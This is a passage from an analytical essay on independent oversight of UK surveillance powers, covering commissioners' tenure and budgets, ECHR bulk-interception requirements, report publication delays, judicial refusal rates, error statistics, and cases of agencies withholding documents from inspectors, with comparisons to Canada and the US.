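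Removing a commissioner before the term ends normally requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The Prime Minister can act alone only after events such as a bankruptcy, a ban on serving as a company director or a prison sentence. These are matters of record, so they leave little room for a pretext. The old interception commissioner also had to be a senior judge but had less protection, because *Scrutiny etc. of investigatory powers*, a part of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, let the appointment set the terms of office.

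The three-year term weakens this protection. Commissioners who want to stay on must be reappointed by the Prime Minister, whose ministers sign many of the warrants the commissioners judge. Parliament has no vote if the Prime Minister lets a term run out. IPCO (2025) announced three such reappointments in one newsletter, so renewal is routine. The risk is probably small for a retired judge who has a pension and doesn't need the work. Germany avoids this risk with a single twelve-year term, but that also keeps a poor appointee in office longer.

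Since October 2024, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has also been able to appoint temporary judicial commissioners if exceptional circumstances cause a shortage and the Home Secretary agrees there is one. They serve up to six months at a time and three years in total. They need no joint recommendation but must still be senior judges.

The biometrics commissioner has none of these protections. Section 20 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* requires no qualification, sets no minimum term and puts no limit on removal. The same is true for the camera commissioner. The Home Secretary appoints both and is also the minister responsible for policing. After a bill to abolish the post ran out of parliamentary time, one recent biometrics commissioner served on an interim basis while the government looked for a permanent one.

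Much of the work concerns technology and police practice, which is a good reason not to require a judge for this role. Parliament could still give someone who isn't a judge, such as a professor, security of tenure by setting a fixed term and requiring a vote of both Houses to remove them.

Scotland's parliament nominates the country's biometrics commissioner, and its corporate body, a group of members who run the parliament's services, provides the money. Under the *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020*, that body can tell the commissioner where to have an office, whether to share staff with other officeholders, and what form and content the annual report should have, but it cannot direct investigations.

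Scottish ministers keep some influence because any new code of practice the commissioner prepares for the police takes effect only if they approve it. They can't rewrite the code without the commissioner's consent, but they can refuse it if they give reasons.

### What the Strasbourg court requires

On 25 May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights set minimum requirements for bulk interception in two cases, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. In bulk interception, an agency collects large quantities of communications and searches them afterwards.

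The court called for "end-to-end safeguards". The agency must assess at every stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, an independent authority must supervise it, and an independent body must be able to review it afterwards. The court then asks whether national law clearly defines:

1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
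2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications;
3. the procedure for authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for sharing it with others;
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and the rules for destruction;
7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and what it can do about a breach;
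8. how independent review afterwards works, and what the reviewing body can do about a breach.

The court weighs the system as a whole, so strength on one point can partly make up for weakness on another.

Britain and Sweden both lost their cases. The British case concerned the law of 2000, which let a minister authorise bulk warrants without independent approval. Applications did not have to include the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a known person without prior internal authorisation. The court did consider the interception commissioner's supervision independent and effective.

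Sweden had a court to authorise interception. But its law had no clear rule for destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and it did not require anyone to consider privacy before sending intelligence abroad. Review after interception was also inadequate. The inspectorate that supervised interception also handled requests from people who thought they had been targets, so it could have to judge its own supervision. It also gave these people no reasoned decision.

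These judgments set weaker requirements for appointments and money than one might expect. The court accepted the Swedish inspectorate as independent even though the government appoints its board. None of the eight points covers an office's budget, although the court also looks at how a system works in practice.

The British judgment also led to more work for the commissioners. The court found that journalists had too little protection, and since 2024 British law has required independent approval before an agency searches bulk material to identify a journalist's confidential material or sources. The commissioners received no money for this new task.

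### The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's budget

Section 238 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Home Secretary to consult the commissioner and then provide the staff, accommodation and equipment that the Home Secretary "considers necessary". The Treasury must approve the number of staff. A commissioner who thinks the office is too small can object, but the Act leaves the judgment to the Home Secretary, so a court would be unlikely to intervene unless the decision was plainly irrational.

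For 2025/26 the Home Secretary allocated IPCO £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). But applications for communications data had grown by 31.5% between 2020 and the end of 2024, and the office expected them to grow another 8 to 9% in 2025. Applications to renew the deployment of an undercover officer also rose, from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten in 2024. Each renewal requires an inspection, a report and a judicial commissioner's approval.

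IPCO lists eight responsibilities the commissioner has taken on since 2017 without extra funding. Besides the protection for journalists, they include checking how officials follow the rules on detainees held overseas, reviewing crimes that agencies authorise informants to commit, and overseeing a data-sharing agreement with the United States. IPCO acknowledges that some of these create little work. But a minister can add a duty by regulation without having to fund it, and small duties add up over several years.

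The office has saved money partly by using less of its judges' time. In October 2024 it went from fifteen judicial commissioners working 90 days a year to thirteen working 80, which cut the total by 23%, from 1,350 days to 1,040. IPCO expected no reduction in the service for authorisations. It has also carried out more inspections remotely and extended the timetable for one of its main IT projects.

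When Brian Leveson, the commissioner, sent the report to the Prime Minister in July 2025, his office did not yet know how the government's Spending Review would affect its budget for 2026/27 and 2027/28. It warned that further cuts would probably mean less frequent or shallower inspections, slower decisions on communications data, or both. Making inspections shallower would be easier, because slower decisions would delay police investigations and the police would complain.

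The last interception commissioner, Stanley Burnton, foresaw part of this problem. In IOCCO's final annual report, he urged the government to give the new office enough resources to oversee well and to avoid delaying important investigations. The risk of delay is more likely to persuade a Home Secretary, but it justifies resources only for the staff who handle approvals.

In Canada, parliament votes money directly to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner. The office's *Quarterly Financial Report* listed about C$2.7 million as available to it at the end of 2024. Direct funding is only a partial safeguard, because the government still proposes the amount. But a cut appears in the office's own accounts, where members of parliament can ask about it.

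### The dispute over Parliament's intelligence committee

Ministers can also control the resources of a parliamentary overseer. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a statutory body of nine members from both Houses, oversees Britain's intelligence agencies and parts of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office has controlled the committee's staff and money.

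After the Justice and Security Act 2013, the office of the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament was allocated 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million. The Cabinet Office cut this to nine posts and £1.425 million for 2024/25, according to the committee's *Press Notice* on its annual report for 2023 to 2025. Over roughly the same period, annual spending by the organisations the committee oversees grew by £3 billion. The committee said it was "at times" unable to perform its statutory functions.

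The committee asked for fifteen extra posts for a short period. The Deputy Prime Minister agreed shortly before the 2024 election, but officials had not acted by the time Parliament was dissolved. The committee then ceased to exist for more than six months and had to raise the matter again with the new government in January 2025.

Relations improved after that. The Prime Minister met the committee in July 2025, the first such meeting in more than a decade, and promised to explore options for securing its independence. The government confirmed the extra posts, and the committee began recruiting to relieve its staff shortage. The committee still wanted an office independent of the executive and a wider remit. New teams doing intelligence work had appeared in other departments, and the government had not updated the memorandum that lists which bodies the committee oversees.

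The Prime Minister also has a say in what the committee publishes, because he must first consider whether any of a report would damage the agencies' work. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2025) sent him its report on Iran on 27 March 2025 and asked for a reply within the conventional ten days. The report came out in July.

An earlier report, on Russian influence in British politics, took longer. It was due in March 2019 but appeared only after that December's general election, under a successor committee. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, says the delay was "seemingly" due to the report's conclusions and not to any need to protect secrets. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies, because in either case the government can say it is still checking the text. A binding deadline would help by making the government name the passages it objected to.

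### Who can publish, and when

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must report to the Prime Minister as soon as reasonably practicable after the end of each year. The report must cover how often agencies used their powers, the errors identified and the office's resources. The Prime Minister must publish it and lay it before Parliament, with a statement of whether any passages have been left out. Section 234 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the Prime Minister leave out passages after consulting the commissioner, who cannot veto the omissions. The grounds include national security and the very broad "contrary to the public interest".

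The Act sets no deadline for the Prime Minister to lay a report before Parliament. Leveson sent him the report for 2024 on 24 July 2025, and he laid it on 16 December, 145 days later. Leveson had already had the text checked for accuracy and sensitivity, and he had no secret details to send separately that year. The Prime Minister told both Houses that the report contained nothing too sensitive to publish (Starmer, 2025), so he removed no secrets during the delay.

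This was still one of the quicker reports. IPCO's *Annual Reports* page shows that the report for 2023 came out on 22 May 2025, almost seventeen months after the end of that year. Each of the first eight reports came out at least eleven months after the end of its year. By the time Parliament reads about a problem, the agency may have fixed it or repeated it for another year.

Canada's committee of parliamentarians on national security, NSICOP, also reports to the Prime Minister, who may have secret material removed but must put the report before parliament within thirty sitting days. NSICOP's *2025 Annual Report of the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians* (2026) reached parliament on 8 June 2026. The committee's notice gives the date of delivery to the Prime Minister as 30 March 2025. The year is presumably an error for 2026, in which case the report reached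 parliament ten weeks after delivery.

Other countries limit the minister's control in different ways. In Australia, the minister may remove sensitive passages from the inspector-general's annual report, but the Leader of the Opposition receives the full version in confidence. In the United States, the head of an agency must pass an inspector general's half-yearly report to Congress within thirty days, and may add comments but not change the text.

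The British camera commissioner has almost no powers but unusually good publication rights. Under section 35 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, the minister must lay the commissioner's report before Parliament and the commissioner must publish it. The section gives the minister no power to remove material from the report. The minister would have little use for such a power, since a commissioner with no right to documents is unlikely to have much secret information.

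The Scottish biometrics commissioner can report on any relevant matter at any time and decides what to leave out of these reports in the public interest. The commissioner also publishes the police's replies to recommendations and can publicise a failure to reply.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner can also write a special report at any time, but it goes to the Prime Minister. The Act allows the commissioner to publish it "if requested to do so by the Prime Minister". Publication was an issue during an investigation into MI5's handling of an informant known as Agent X. In *Agent X Progress update*, Leveson told the Attorney General that he expected a first draft in mid-March 2026 but had "limited control" over the steps needed before any report could become public. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, he submitted a secret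 version to the Prime Minister, the Home Secretary and two courts on 6 July, and a separate open version followed.

The public has no other formal way to obtain the office's papers. The 2024 amending Act added IPCO to the security bodies whose information is absolutely exempt from freedom of information requests. Leveson has said he still intends to be as open as he can, and the office publishes much voluntarily, but a less open successor would have to publish very little beyond the annual report.

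### Errors and the people they affect

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner learns much of what it knows about breaches from error reports by the bodies that committed them. These bodies have to report only the errors they know about, so an agency with poor records may report fewer than a careful one. Staff can also go to the commissioner directly. Section 237 protects them from claims for breach of confidence, but not if they disclose personal data in breach of data protection law.

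The Home Office sponsors the commissioner's office and also drafts the main codes of practice that list reportable errors, so it helps define what counts as one. The commissioner must keep the definition under review but can't change it.

The commissioner tells a person about an error only if it caused them significant harm and telling them is in the public interest. To judge the public interest, the commissioner must weigh the effect on the person against any damage that telling them would do to national security, crime prevention, the economy or the work of the intelligence services. The annual report must give the number of errors, the number that were serious and the number of people told. For 2024, no reported error met the definition of serious.

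The 2024 Act set a lower threshold for a different group of victims. Secrecy rules had prevented telecoms operators from reporting some data breaches to the Information Commissioner. Operators must now report these breaches to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who passes the details to the Information Commissioner. The Information Commissioner decides whether the breach is serious, meaning likely to cause "a high risk to the rights and freedoms of individuals". If it is serious and telling the person affected is in the public interest, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must do so.

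A high risk is enough if a phone company leaks someone's records, but if an intelligence agency unlawfully obtains the same records, the person must already have suffered significant harm. It is hard to see why the agency's victim should have the weaker right. Secrecy doesn't explain the difference, because the public-interest test already deals with it in both cases.

### Gaps after the 2024 Act

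IPCO has asked the Home Office to fix several problems that the 2024 Act left in place. One concerns intelligence from foreign partners. The law requires a judicial commissioner's involvement when GCHQ intercepts a conversation between a lawyer and a client under its own warrant, but not when an ally sends GCHQ the same conversation. GCHQ voluntarily refers such material from allies to a commissioner, and Leveson wants a statute to require this.

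A second gap lies between the two regulators. An intelligence agency must normally tell the Information Commissioner about a serious data breach, but not if the breach is also a relevant error under the 2016 Act. In that case only the Investigatory Powers Commissioner hears of it, and that office cannot enforce data protection law. The office could pass the matter on but considers itself badly placed to do so because of the secrecy involved.

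The definition of communications data is also still unclear. Electronic payments, for example, appear to generate communications data, which affects how police may obtain financial records. IPCO told the Home Office that part of its draft guidance on this did not reflect the correct legal analysis. A commissioner can't reliably count breaches of a rule if the police and the Home Office disagree about what it covers.

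One of the Act's new powers may be difficult to inspect. It lets the intelligence agencies examine large datasets held by others, subject to the double lock. The agencies don't want to leave a record on an outside system of whom they searched for, and in many cases recording access may be technically impossible. Inspectors may therefore have no log to use when checking a search that a judge approved beforehand.

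## What official figures and comparative studies show

IPCO reported 393 inspections in 2024. Its judicial commissioners refused 13 applications and sought clarification in 93 cases, and it recorded 1,730 errors that led to the disclosure of communications data. People outside government will never see a warrant, so they have little other evidence for judging whether the office works. The figures are easy to misread, especially the number of refusals.

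### How often the judges refuse

Public bodies obtained 363,656 warrants and authorisations in 2024, but judges never saw most of these cases. About 95% were authorisations for communications data, which IPCO's staff or the requesting bodies usually grant, and senior officials approve ordinary surveillance without a judge. Dividing the judges' 13 refusals by the total therefore gives a misleadingly low refusal rate of 0.0036%, or about one in 28,000.

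A fair calculation includes only the applications that a commissioner could have refused:

| Type of application | Considered | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking a target's equipment | 3,036 | 8 | 0.26% |
| Intercepting a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 | 2.1% |
| Holding a class of bulk personal datasets | 90 | 1 | 1.1% |
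| All other types | 886 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **7,215** | **13** | **0.18%** |

This comes to one refusal in 555, a rate fifty times higher than the first. The total leaves out 658 authorisations for informants and undercover officers to commit crimes, because the commissioners are told about these but can't refuse them. It also leaves out 102 renewals for undercover officers, which IPCO lists separately. The commissioners refused none of these, and including them would barely change the rate.

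The refusal rates in the table differ a lot. Legally privileged material is mostly confidential exchanges between lawyers and their clients, and an agency that collects some must ask a commissioner before keeping it for use. From 2018 to 2024 the commissioners refused 19 of 872 such requests, or 2.2%, so the 2024 rate was not a one-off. One likely reason the rates differ is that the agency already has the privileged material, so the commissioner can weigh what it contains, whereas an agency applying for a warrant can only predict what it will find.

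### What a low refusal rate can mean

Suppose that judges never refuse a sound application. The refusal rate is then the product of two numbers that nobody knows:

*refusal rate = share of applications that are defective × share of defective applications that the judges catch*

An annual report could show the same refusal rate, 0.18%, whether the agencies are careful or the judges are lenient. If 0.2% of applications are defective and the judges catch 90% of them, one or two bad applications get through in a year, and the agencies have probably learned to apply carefully because they could be refused. If 5% are defective and lenient judges catch only 3.6% of those, about 350 bad applications get through.

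Commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases, about seven for every refusal. In most of these cases, the applicant supplied the missing information or revised the application, and the commissioner then approved it. This is some evidence that commissioners don't approve applications automatically, although the count doesn't distinguish a query about a date from a challenge to the whole case for a warrant.

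The figures for communications data are more informative because IPCO publishes every outcome. Its staff, rather than its judges, decide these applications. In 2024 they rejected 65 out of 320,539, or about one in 4,900. They returned 29,129 for more work, or one in eleven, and applicants withdrew 8,558. The most common reason for a return was that the applicant had not shown the data was necessary, followed by proportionality, and together these made up about 30% of the recorded reasons. Many of the rest were more clerical, such as wrong dates.

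Outright rejections fell from 244 in 2020 to 65 in 2024, while applications rose by 45%. This does not by itself show that scrutiny weakened, because staff had mostly stopped using outright rejection but still returned a similar share of the applications they decided, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2024. IPCO calls the latest increase in returns "slight", but returns rose by 28% in one year while applications rose by 9%. IPCO attributes the increase partly to more complex applications and a wider definition of communications data.

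A stronger test would be a blind re-review, in which a second judge reads a random sample of approved applications mixed with some that contain planted faults, without knowing which are which. The planted faults would show how many defects judges catch. The sample needn't be large. In the lenient case above, nearly 5% of approved applications are bad, so a sample of 300 should contain about fourteen bad ones, compared with probably none in the careful case.

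However, a second judge reading the same file would still miss anything the applicant had left out. Finding omissions requires someone to compare the application with the agency's own records. The US Justice Department's inspector general did this in 2020 for 25 FBI applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that approves intelligence surveillance inside the United States. Checked against the FBI's supporting files, all 25 contained errors or unsupported facts. The department later told the court that very few of the errors were material, but the court had not known about any of the errors when it approved the applications.

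### Refusal rates abroad

Statistics from the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court show how much a refusal rate depends on what officials count. In roughly its first three decades, the court refused about a dozen of some 34,000 applications. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the court had reviewed three months of applications and found that 24.4% had changed substantially after its questions. The earlier statistics left out these changes because they counted only final applications.

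Congress changed the reporting rules in 2015. For 2018, the Administrative Office of the US Courts reported 1,318 applications. The court refused 30 in full and 42 in part, and approved 261 with changes. The refusal rate is 2.3% if only full refusals count, 5.5% if partial refusals are included, and 25% if changes are included too. Judges may have become somewhat stricter after the Snowden disclosures, but much of the difference from the old figures comes from the change in how refusals are counted.

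The British figure of 0.18% is more comparable to the old American one because it counts final refusals. Adding all 93 clarifications raises it to at most 1.5%, still far below 25%. The gap may partly be because a British warrant application has to satisfy officials and usually a minister before a judge sees it, so much of the rewriting happens earlier and is not counted.

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, Simon Noël, decides far fewer cases. His office's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026) lists 14 authorisations for the year, 13 approved in full and one in part. Its figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to 58 decisions, including one refusal, eight partial approvals and one approval with conditions. The office therefore refused nine authorisations (15.5%) in whole or in part.

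The more than eightyfold difference between Canada and Britain is a poor measure of their relative strictness, because a Canadian authorisation can cover a whole category of intelligence work, while most British warrants concern a particular target or operation. The one partial approval in 2025 involved nine classes of otherwise illegal acts that staff and informants of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) could commit. Noël approved the eight he had seen before and refused a new one. That is one refusal in nine when counting classes, but none when counting whole authorisations. The numbers are also so small that one unusual year can dominate them. Five of the nine full or partial refusals came in 2023.

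Noël's published reasons are more useful than his refusal rate. He rejected the new class because the minister had not explained how some of the acts would stay within the law's absolute limits, such as the bans on causing bodily harm and detaining people. The minister had also not considered the effect on institutions such as universities and the press. Readers can judge whether these objections are serious, which they can't do for the 13 British refusals in a table.

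He also checks what earlier approvals produced. When CSIS asked to renew its permission to keep a foreign dataset, he noted that it had searched the data so rarely in five years that its case for keeping the data looked weaker. He approved the renewal, but he had evidence of how the data had been used, which a first application could not include.

In the Netherlands, TIB found a few per cent of ministers' permissions unlawful in its first year, 2018–19. A new body applying a new law might well refuse more at first, because the agencies don't yet know what it will accept. Comparing TIB's first-year figures with those of an established British office would therefore exaggerate the difference.

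### What the inspection count leaves out

IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 157 of police and other law enforcement agencies, 84 of local councils, 53 of prisons, and 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Councils had one inspection for about every eight authorisations they obtained, while the intelligence agencies and the ministry had one for about every 480.

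IPCO counts each team's visit as one inspection, whatever its depth, and an inspection at an intelligence agency is presumably much larger than one at a council, so the counts don't show that inspectors neglect MI5. Since 2023, councils have first submitted a written assessment, which IPCO uses to decide whether to inspect them in person or remotely. Because depth doesn't affect the count, IPCO could also raise its total by replacing one deep inspection with several light ones, and a tight budget gives it a reason to do so.

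The findings are better evidence of what inspectors can do. In 2024 they visited every police undercover unit in the country, interviewed staff and examined a selection of operations. They found generally good compliance and made 17 recommendations, all of which the national police lead endorsed. At 11 Scottish prisons, they found that many staff were monitoring prisoners' calls and mail without clear guidance, so the prison service could not show that this interception was necessary and proportionate. A review of national policy might have missed this, because the rules existed but prisons were applying them inconsistently.

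### Whether more errors mean worse conduct

The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. At MI5 the number rose from 143 to 203. IPCO attributes MI5's increase to the agency's stricter auditing of the reasons staff record when they search bulk personal datasets. Errors of that kind rose from 43 to 113, mostly because of typing mistakes, while MI5's other errors fell from 100 to 90. So the rise reflects better checking, and these figures show no sign that conduct got worse.

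GCHQ's errors almost doubled, from 59 to 116. Most of the increase was in bulk interception, and IPCO again attributes that part to better reporting by staff and internal reviews.

The National Crime Agency's errors in handling intercepted material rose from 18 to 47. Some came to light because the agency looked for old problems, but IPCO also found poor training and staff who didn't follow guidance. The rate had not begun to fall by the end of the year, and Leveson raised it with the agency's head as a matter of substantial concern. An increase like this can reflect both the agency's conduct and its reporting, and an outsider needs the inspectors' explanation to tell them apart.

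Reportable errors in communications data rose by about 12% in 2024, from 1,551 to 1,730, but authorisations rose by 8%, so the error rate barely changed, from 0.49% to 0.50%. The rate had risen more the year before, from 0.35% in 2022. Part of the recent increase occurred because the law's scope changed and police failed to apply new guidance on online data that they had previously obtained under other powers.

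Errors by phone and internet companies offer a rare check on self-reporting, because the police who receive the wrong data can also notice the mistake. The companies were responsible for 360 errors in 2024 but reported only 39 of them directly to IPCO. Public authorities reported the other 321. The companies didn't necessarily hide anything, since an officer who receives the wrong person's records may notice before the company does. An intelligence agency searching its own database has no such recipient to catch its mistakes. The most useful addition to the annual report would be the share of each agency's errors that inspectors found before the agency did.

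The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) investigated nine potentially serious communications data errors in 2024. Officers trying to reach people in danger went to the wrong address because of an administrative mistake. The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, decided that the people at those addresses had not suffered significant harm, so none of them received a letter about the mistake.

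IPCO published its report for 2025 on 29 October 2026. Four errors in 2025 met the definition of serious, compared with none in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). Applications for communications data rose by 6% to 349,097, somewhat less than IPCO had forecast. IPCO authorised 316,961 of them, or 91%, compared with 89% the year before. In a speech at IPCO's own event, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, spoke of more than 350,000 authorised requests, while the report gives 346,998 authorisations. EconoTimes points out that it isn't clear how his number relates to the report's.

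A count of errors does not capture some of the worst problems in the 2025 report. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog says* (Martin, 2026) reports that GCHQ had lost track of thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other portable devices, some of which may hold intercepted data. GCHQ described this as a fault in its records and said it had acted on all IPCO's recommendations. In a separate case, an unusual internet application made GCHQ's method for finding unknown suspects unreliable. As a result, on five occasions officers stopped people at ports or airports, detained them, copied their devices and took their biometrics. IPCO accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the fault. That may be fair, but the people GCHQ misidentified were still detained, and a count of rule-breaking measures that kind of harm poorly.

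In its 2024 report, IPCO said that none of the intelligence agencies' errors pointed to a systemic failure of safeguards. That reassurance is limited, because the report left out the Agent X case, on which IPCO had done no inspection work that year. The 2024 error tables therefore contain nothing about the case, which IPCO later covered in a separate report.

### Whether anyone carries out the recommendations

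The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Outcomes Report 2021-25* (2026) gives a fairly full account of what happened to 18 recommendations from five reviews. The policing bodies accepted all 18 and drew up action plans but have completed far fewer, so the acceptance rate is a poor guide to how much has changed. At least eight are complete: the four on children and vulnerable adults, two of seven on DNA, and two of four on searching stored images of faces. The rest may only be slow, since the DNA and facial search reviews date from early 2025 and some of the work will take years.

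Completed recommendations don't always have a clear effect. The police took biometrics from 1,851 arrested children in 2024/25, 152 fewer than the year before. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner links the fall to the new policy on children. The policy is a plausible cause, but a similar fall in arrests would have produced the same result, so the comparison needs the number of children arrested in each year.

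The leaflet for people whose biometrics the police take has a similar problem. The office infers from 41,243 eligible custody episodes that the police handed out the same number of leaflets, and suggests that the small number of complaints may mean most people are content. The number may also be small because people who have just been arrested have more pressing concerns than a biometrics complaint.

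The commissioner recommended that Police Scotland note the limited effectiveness of its facial searches of a UK-wide police database. The force paused the searches only later, in response to a laboratory study for the Home Office which found that the software misidentified some groups more often than others.

The most persistent failure in Britain's interception system concerns the Home Office, IPCO's own sponsor department. Police and other agencies manage intercepted material on an ageing computer system that the Home Office runs. IPCO has repeatedly urged the department to replace it. The replacement was due in 2020, then in 2025/26 with fewer functions than planned. In July 2024 the Home Office told IPCO that it would not provide a central replacement and that the agencies would have to develop their own. IPCO called the lack of a full plan "unacceptable" but had no power to order one.

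IPCO made more progress with MI5 by using its access rights. Under an agreement with the United States, British agencies can request data directly from American companies, and a single request can return years of stored messages. IPCO thought MI5 was giving too little attention to whether this was proportionate. MI5 offered to record the period covered by each request in its internal systems, where inspectors could check it afterwards. IPCO disagreed with MI5's reading of the agreement, but before that dispute was settled it used section 235 to require MI5, and every other public authority, to state the period in the information it gives a judicial commissioner for review. MI5 began making the changes in late 2024. The right to demand information had much the same effect as an order, because MI5 had to consider the period before it could state it.

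Canada's commissioner has influence because the agencies have to return to him for renewals. In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years. Commissioner Noël allowed one year, because CSIS had not given him information about a breach in which it kept material on Canadians for too long. CSIS supplied satisfactory answers when it applied for renewal in 2025.

He made 33 remarks in his decisions that year, and he reports in later decisions how the agencies have responded. After earlier remarks, Canada's signals intelligence agency changed its applications to say that it "will", rather than "may", collect information about Canadians incidentally. It also rewrote its computer login notice to tell users that it could collect their personal information for cybersecurity. These changes are modest, but anyone can trace them from the remark to the response. Some of his concerns remain,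 and he has been questioning since 2023 how broadly the agency defines its "supporting activities".

### What comparative research adds

Official figures come from the offices themselves, which have an interest in looking effective. Academic researchers avoid that problem but have to find a way to measure work that is mostly secret.

Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), asked whether legal guarantees of independence make regulators independent in practice. They scored the legal protections of regulators in many countries and compared these scores with how closely the turnover of agency heads followed changes of government. Regulators with stronger legal protection were more independent by this measure, which supports giving oversight officers fixed terms and protection from dismissal. But a government has no reason to replace a head who does what it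 wants, so the measure can count a compliant regulator as independent. The study also covered ordinary regulators, such as those for telecoms and competition, and a minister may behave differently towards an officer who reads secret files.

For its work on intelligence oversight, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights compared the laws of all the member states and interviewed more than 70 people in seven countries, including Britain. The legal comparison is broad but records only what the laws provide. The interviews give a better account of practice, and they produced the finding that expert overseers had led services to improve their own safeguards. But many of the interviewees worked in oversight, so they were partly assessing their own work. Lawyers for an intelligence service might have attributed the same improvements to a court case.

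GUARDINT, a research project with partners in Britain, France and Germany, surveyed journalists and civil society groups in the three countries about their own scrutiny of intelligence services. These groups know about obstacles that official tables do not list, such as the cost of a lawsuit or the difficulty of protecting a source. However, they are unlikely to know whether an inspector has quietly persuaded an agency to fix something, and people who answer a survey on surveillance are likely to care about it more than most.

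Margo Schlanger's *Offices of Goodness* (2014) examines American government offices that can't give orders. These offices sit inside departments and promote a value, such as civil liberties, that the department might otherwise neglect. Schlanger drew heavily on the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, which she had run. In her account, such an office gains influence when others must consult it before they act, and when it has allies outside the department. Without these it risks being ignored, or it may keep its influence by coming to share the department's outlook. Schlanger had direct experience of how such offices negotiate, which few researchers have, but she is not a neutral judge of an office she ran, and her study relies heavily on one department.

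In *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), Shirin Sinnar studied inspectors general's investigations of American counter-terrorism after 2001, including the FBI's use of letters that demand customer records without a judge's approval. The investigations revealed a great deal of secret conduct and led to some changes in procedure, but did much less to compensate victims or hold senior officials responsible. Sinnar chose prominent investigations, which probably show inspectors general at their most effective, so less prominent reviews are unlikely to have done more for the people harmed.

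## Cases of withheld documents and false assurances

An agency can keep information from an inspector by refusing a request or by giving a false answer. An inspector who is refused knows that something is missing and can challenge the refusal. A false answer does more damage, because the inspector may see no reason to keep asking. The eight cases here include refusals, false answers, and two cases in which an overseer found a breach and the authorities then changed the rule. Nearly all the agencies gave reasons, and some of the reasons were good.

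### The Foreign Office's refusal

The Foreign Secretary can authorise British intelligence agencies to do things abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. In November 2023, IPCO's inspectors visited the Foreign Office to check these authorisations and noticed that some applications cited assessments the inspectors had not seen. They asked for the assessments, and the department refused to provide them.

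IPCO reports that officials took the dispute to the Foreign Secretary, who also refused on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election. He considered the assessments outside the commissioner's remit. The department offered to keep giving inspectors a summary of his conclusions, but the department's summary could leave out doubts that an inspector would want to see.

No public authority had ever refused IPCO a document, so Leveson reviewed the matter himself and decided that the Foreign Secretary was wrong about both relevance and remit. After the election he sent the new Foreign Secretary his analysis and a formal demand under his power to compel disclosure. IPCO received the documents in September 2024, ten months after the inspection. When it later asked for similar documents, the department supplied them promptly.

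It is unclear whether the new Foreign Secretary agreed because of the formal demand or because he had no earlier decision of his own to defend. If he had refused too, Leveson would probably have had to go to court over a duty that carries no penalty. The inspectors were also lucky that the applications mentioned the assessments, because they would not otherwise have known about them.

### The US Justice Department and its inspector general

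The US Inspector General Act of 1978 gave inspectors general access to "all records" of the agency they oversee. In 2010 the FBI's lawyers began to argue that this access had exceptions, because separate laws restrict who may see grand jury evidence, wiretap recordings and some credit reports. The lawyers searched files for such material before releasing them to the Justice Department's inspector general, and this delayed several reviews.

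This dispute was public because the inspector general, Michael Horowitz, complained about it to Congress. The department's leaders gave permission when he asked for restricted material, but he objected that he shouldn't need permission from people whose department he was investigating.

In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch, largely agreed with the FBI. It reasoned that Congress had set out in detail who could see this material, and that a general phrase in another law was not clear enough to override those rules. The secrecy laws have a serious purpose. Grand jury secrecy, for example, protects people whom prosecutors investigate but never charge. The opinion still let the inspector general see restricted material for many purposes, but the department's lawyers could dispute whether a particular purpose qualified. Commerce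 Department officials soon relied on the opinion to withhold trade records from their own inspector general.

Horowitz could not subpoena his own department, so he used his right to report to Congress. Congress responded in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which gives inspectors general access to agency records despite any other law, unless a provision passed by Congress expressly names them and limits their access. There is little sign that the FBI was hiding any particular misconduct, but its lawyers slowed an inspector general's work for six years by reading the word "all" narrowly.

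### Police Scotland's evidence in the cloud

In early 2023 Police Scotland was testing a new system for sharing digital evidence with prosecutors and defence lawyers, and the Scottish biometrics commissioner did not know whether the force could show that the system was lawful. He lacked this basic information even though the force had not refused to give him a document. Axon, an American company, supplied the software, which ran on Microsoft's cloud. British law puts strict conditions on sending police data abroad, and American authorities can demand data from American companies even when the companies store it outside the United States.

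The problem came to light in April 2023, when the trade publication Computer Weekly reported that the police's own assessment had recorded serious data protection concerns and that the trial had gone ahead anyway. Plastow, the commissioner, then served an information notice to find out whether biometric data had gone into the system and how the force was complying with data protection law.

The force replied that it considered the system lawful. Plastow remained concerned, but he does not enforce data protection law. The Information Commissioner's office, which does, later advised that police forces may use such cloud services if they have proper safeguards. The force kept using the system.

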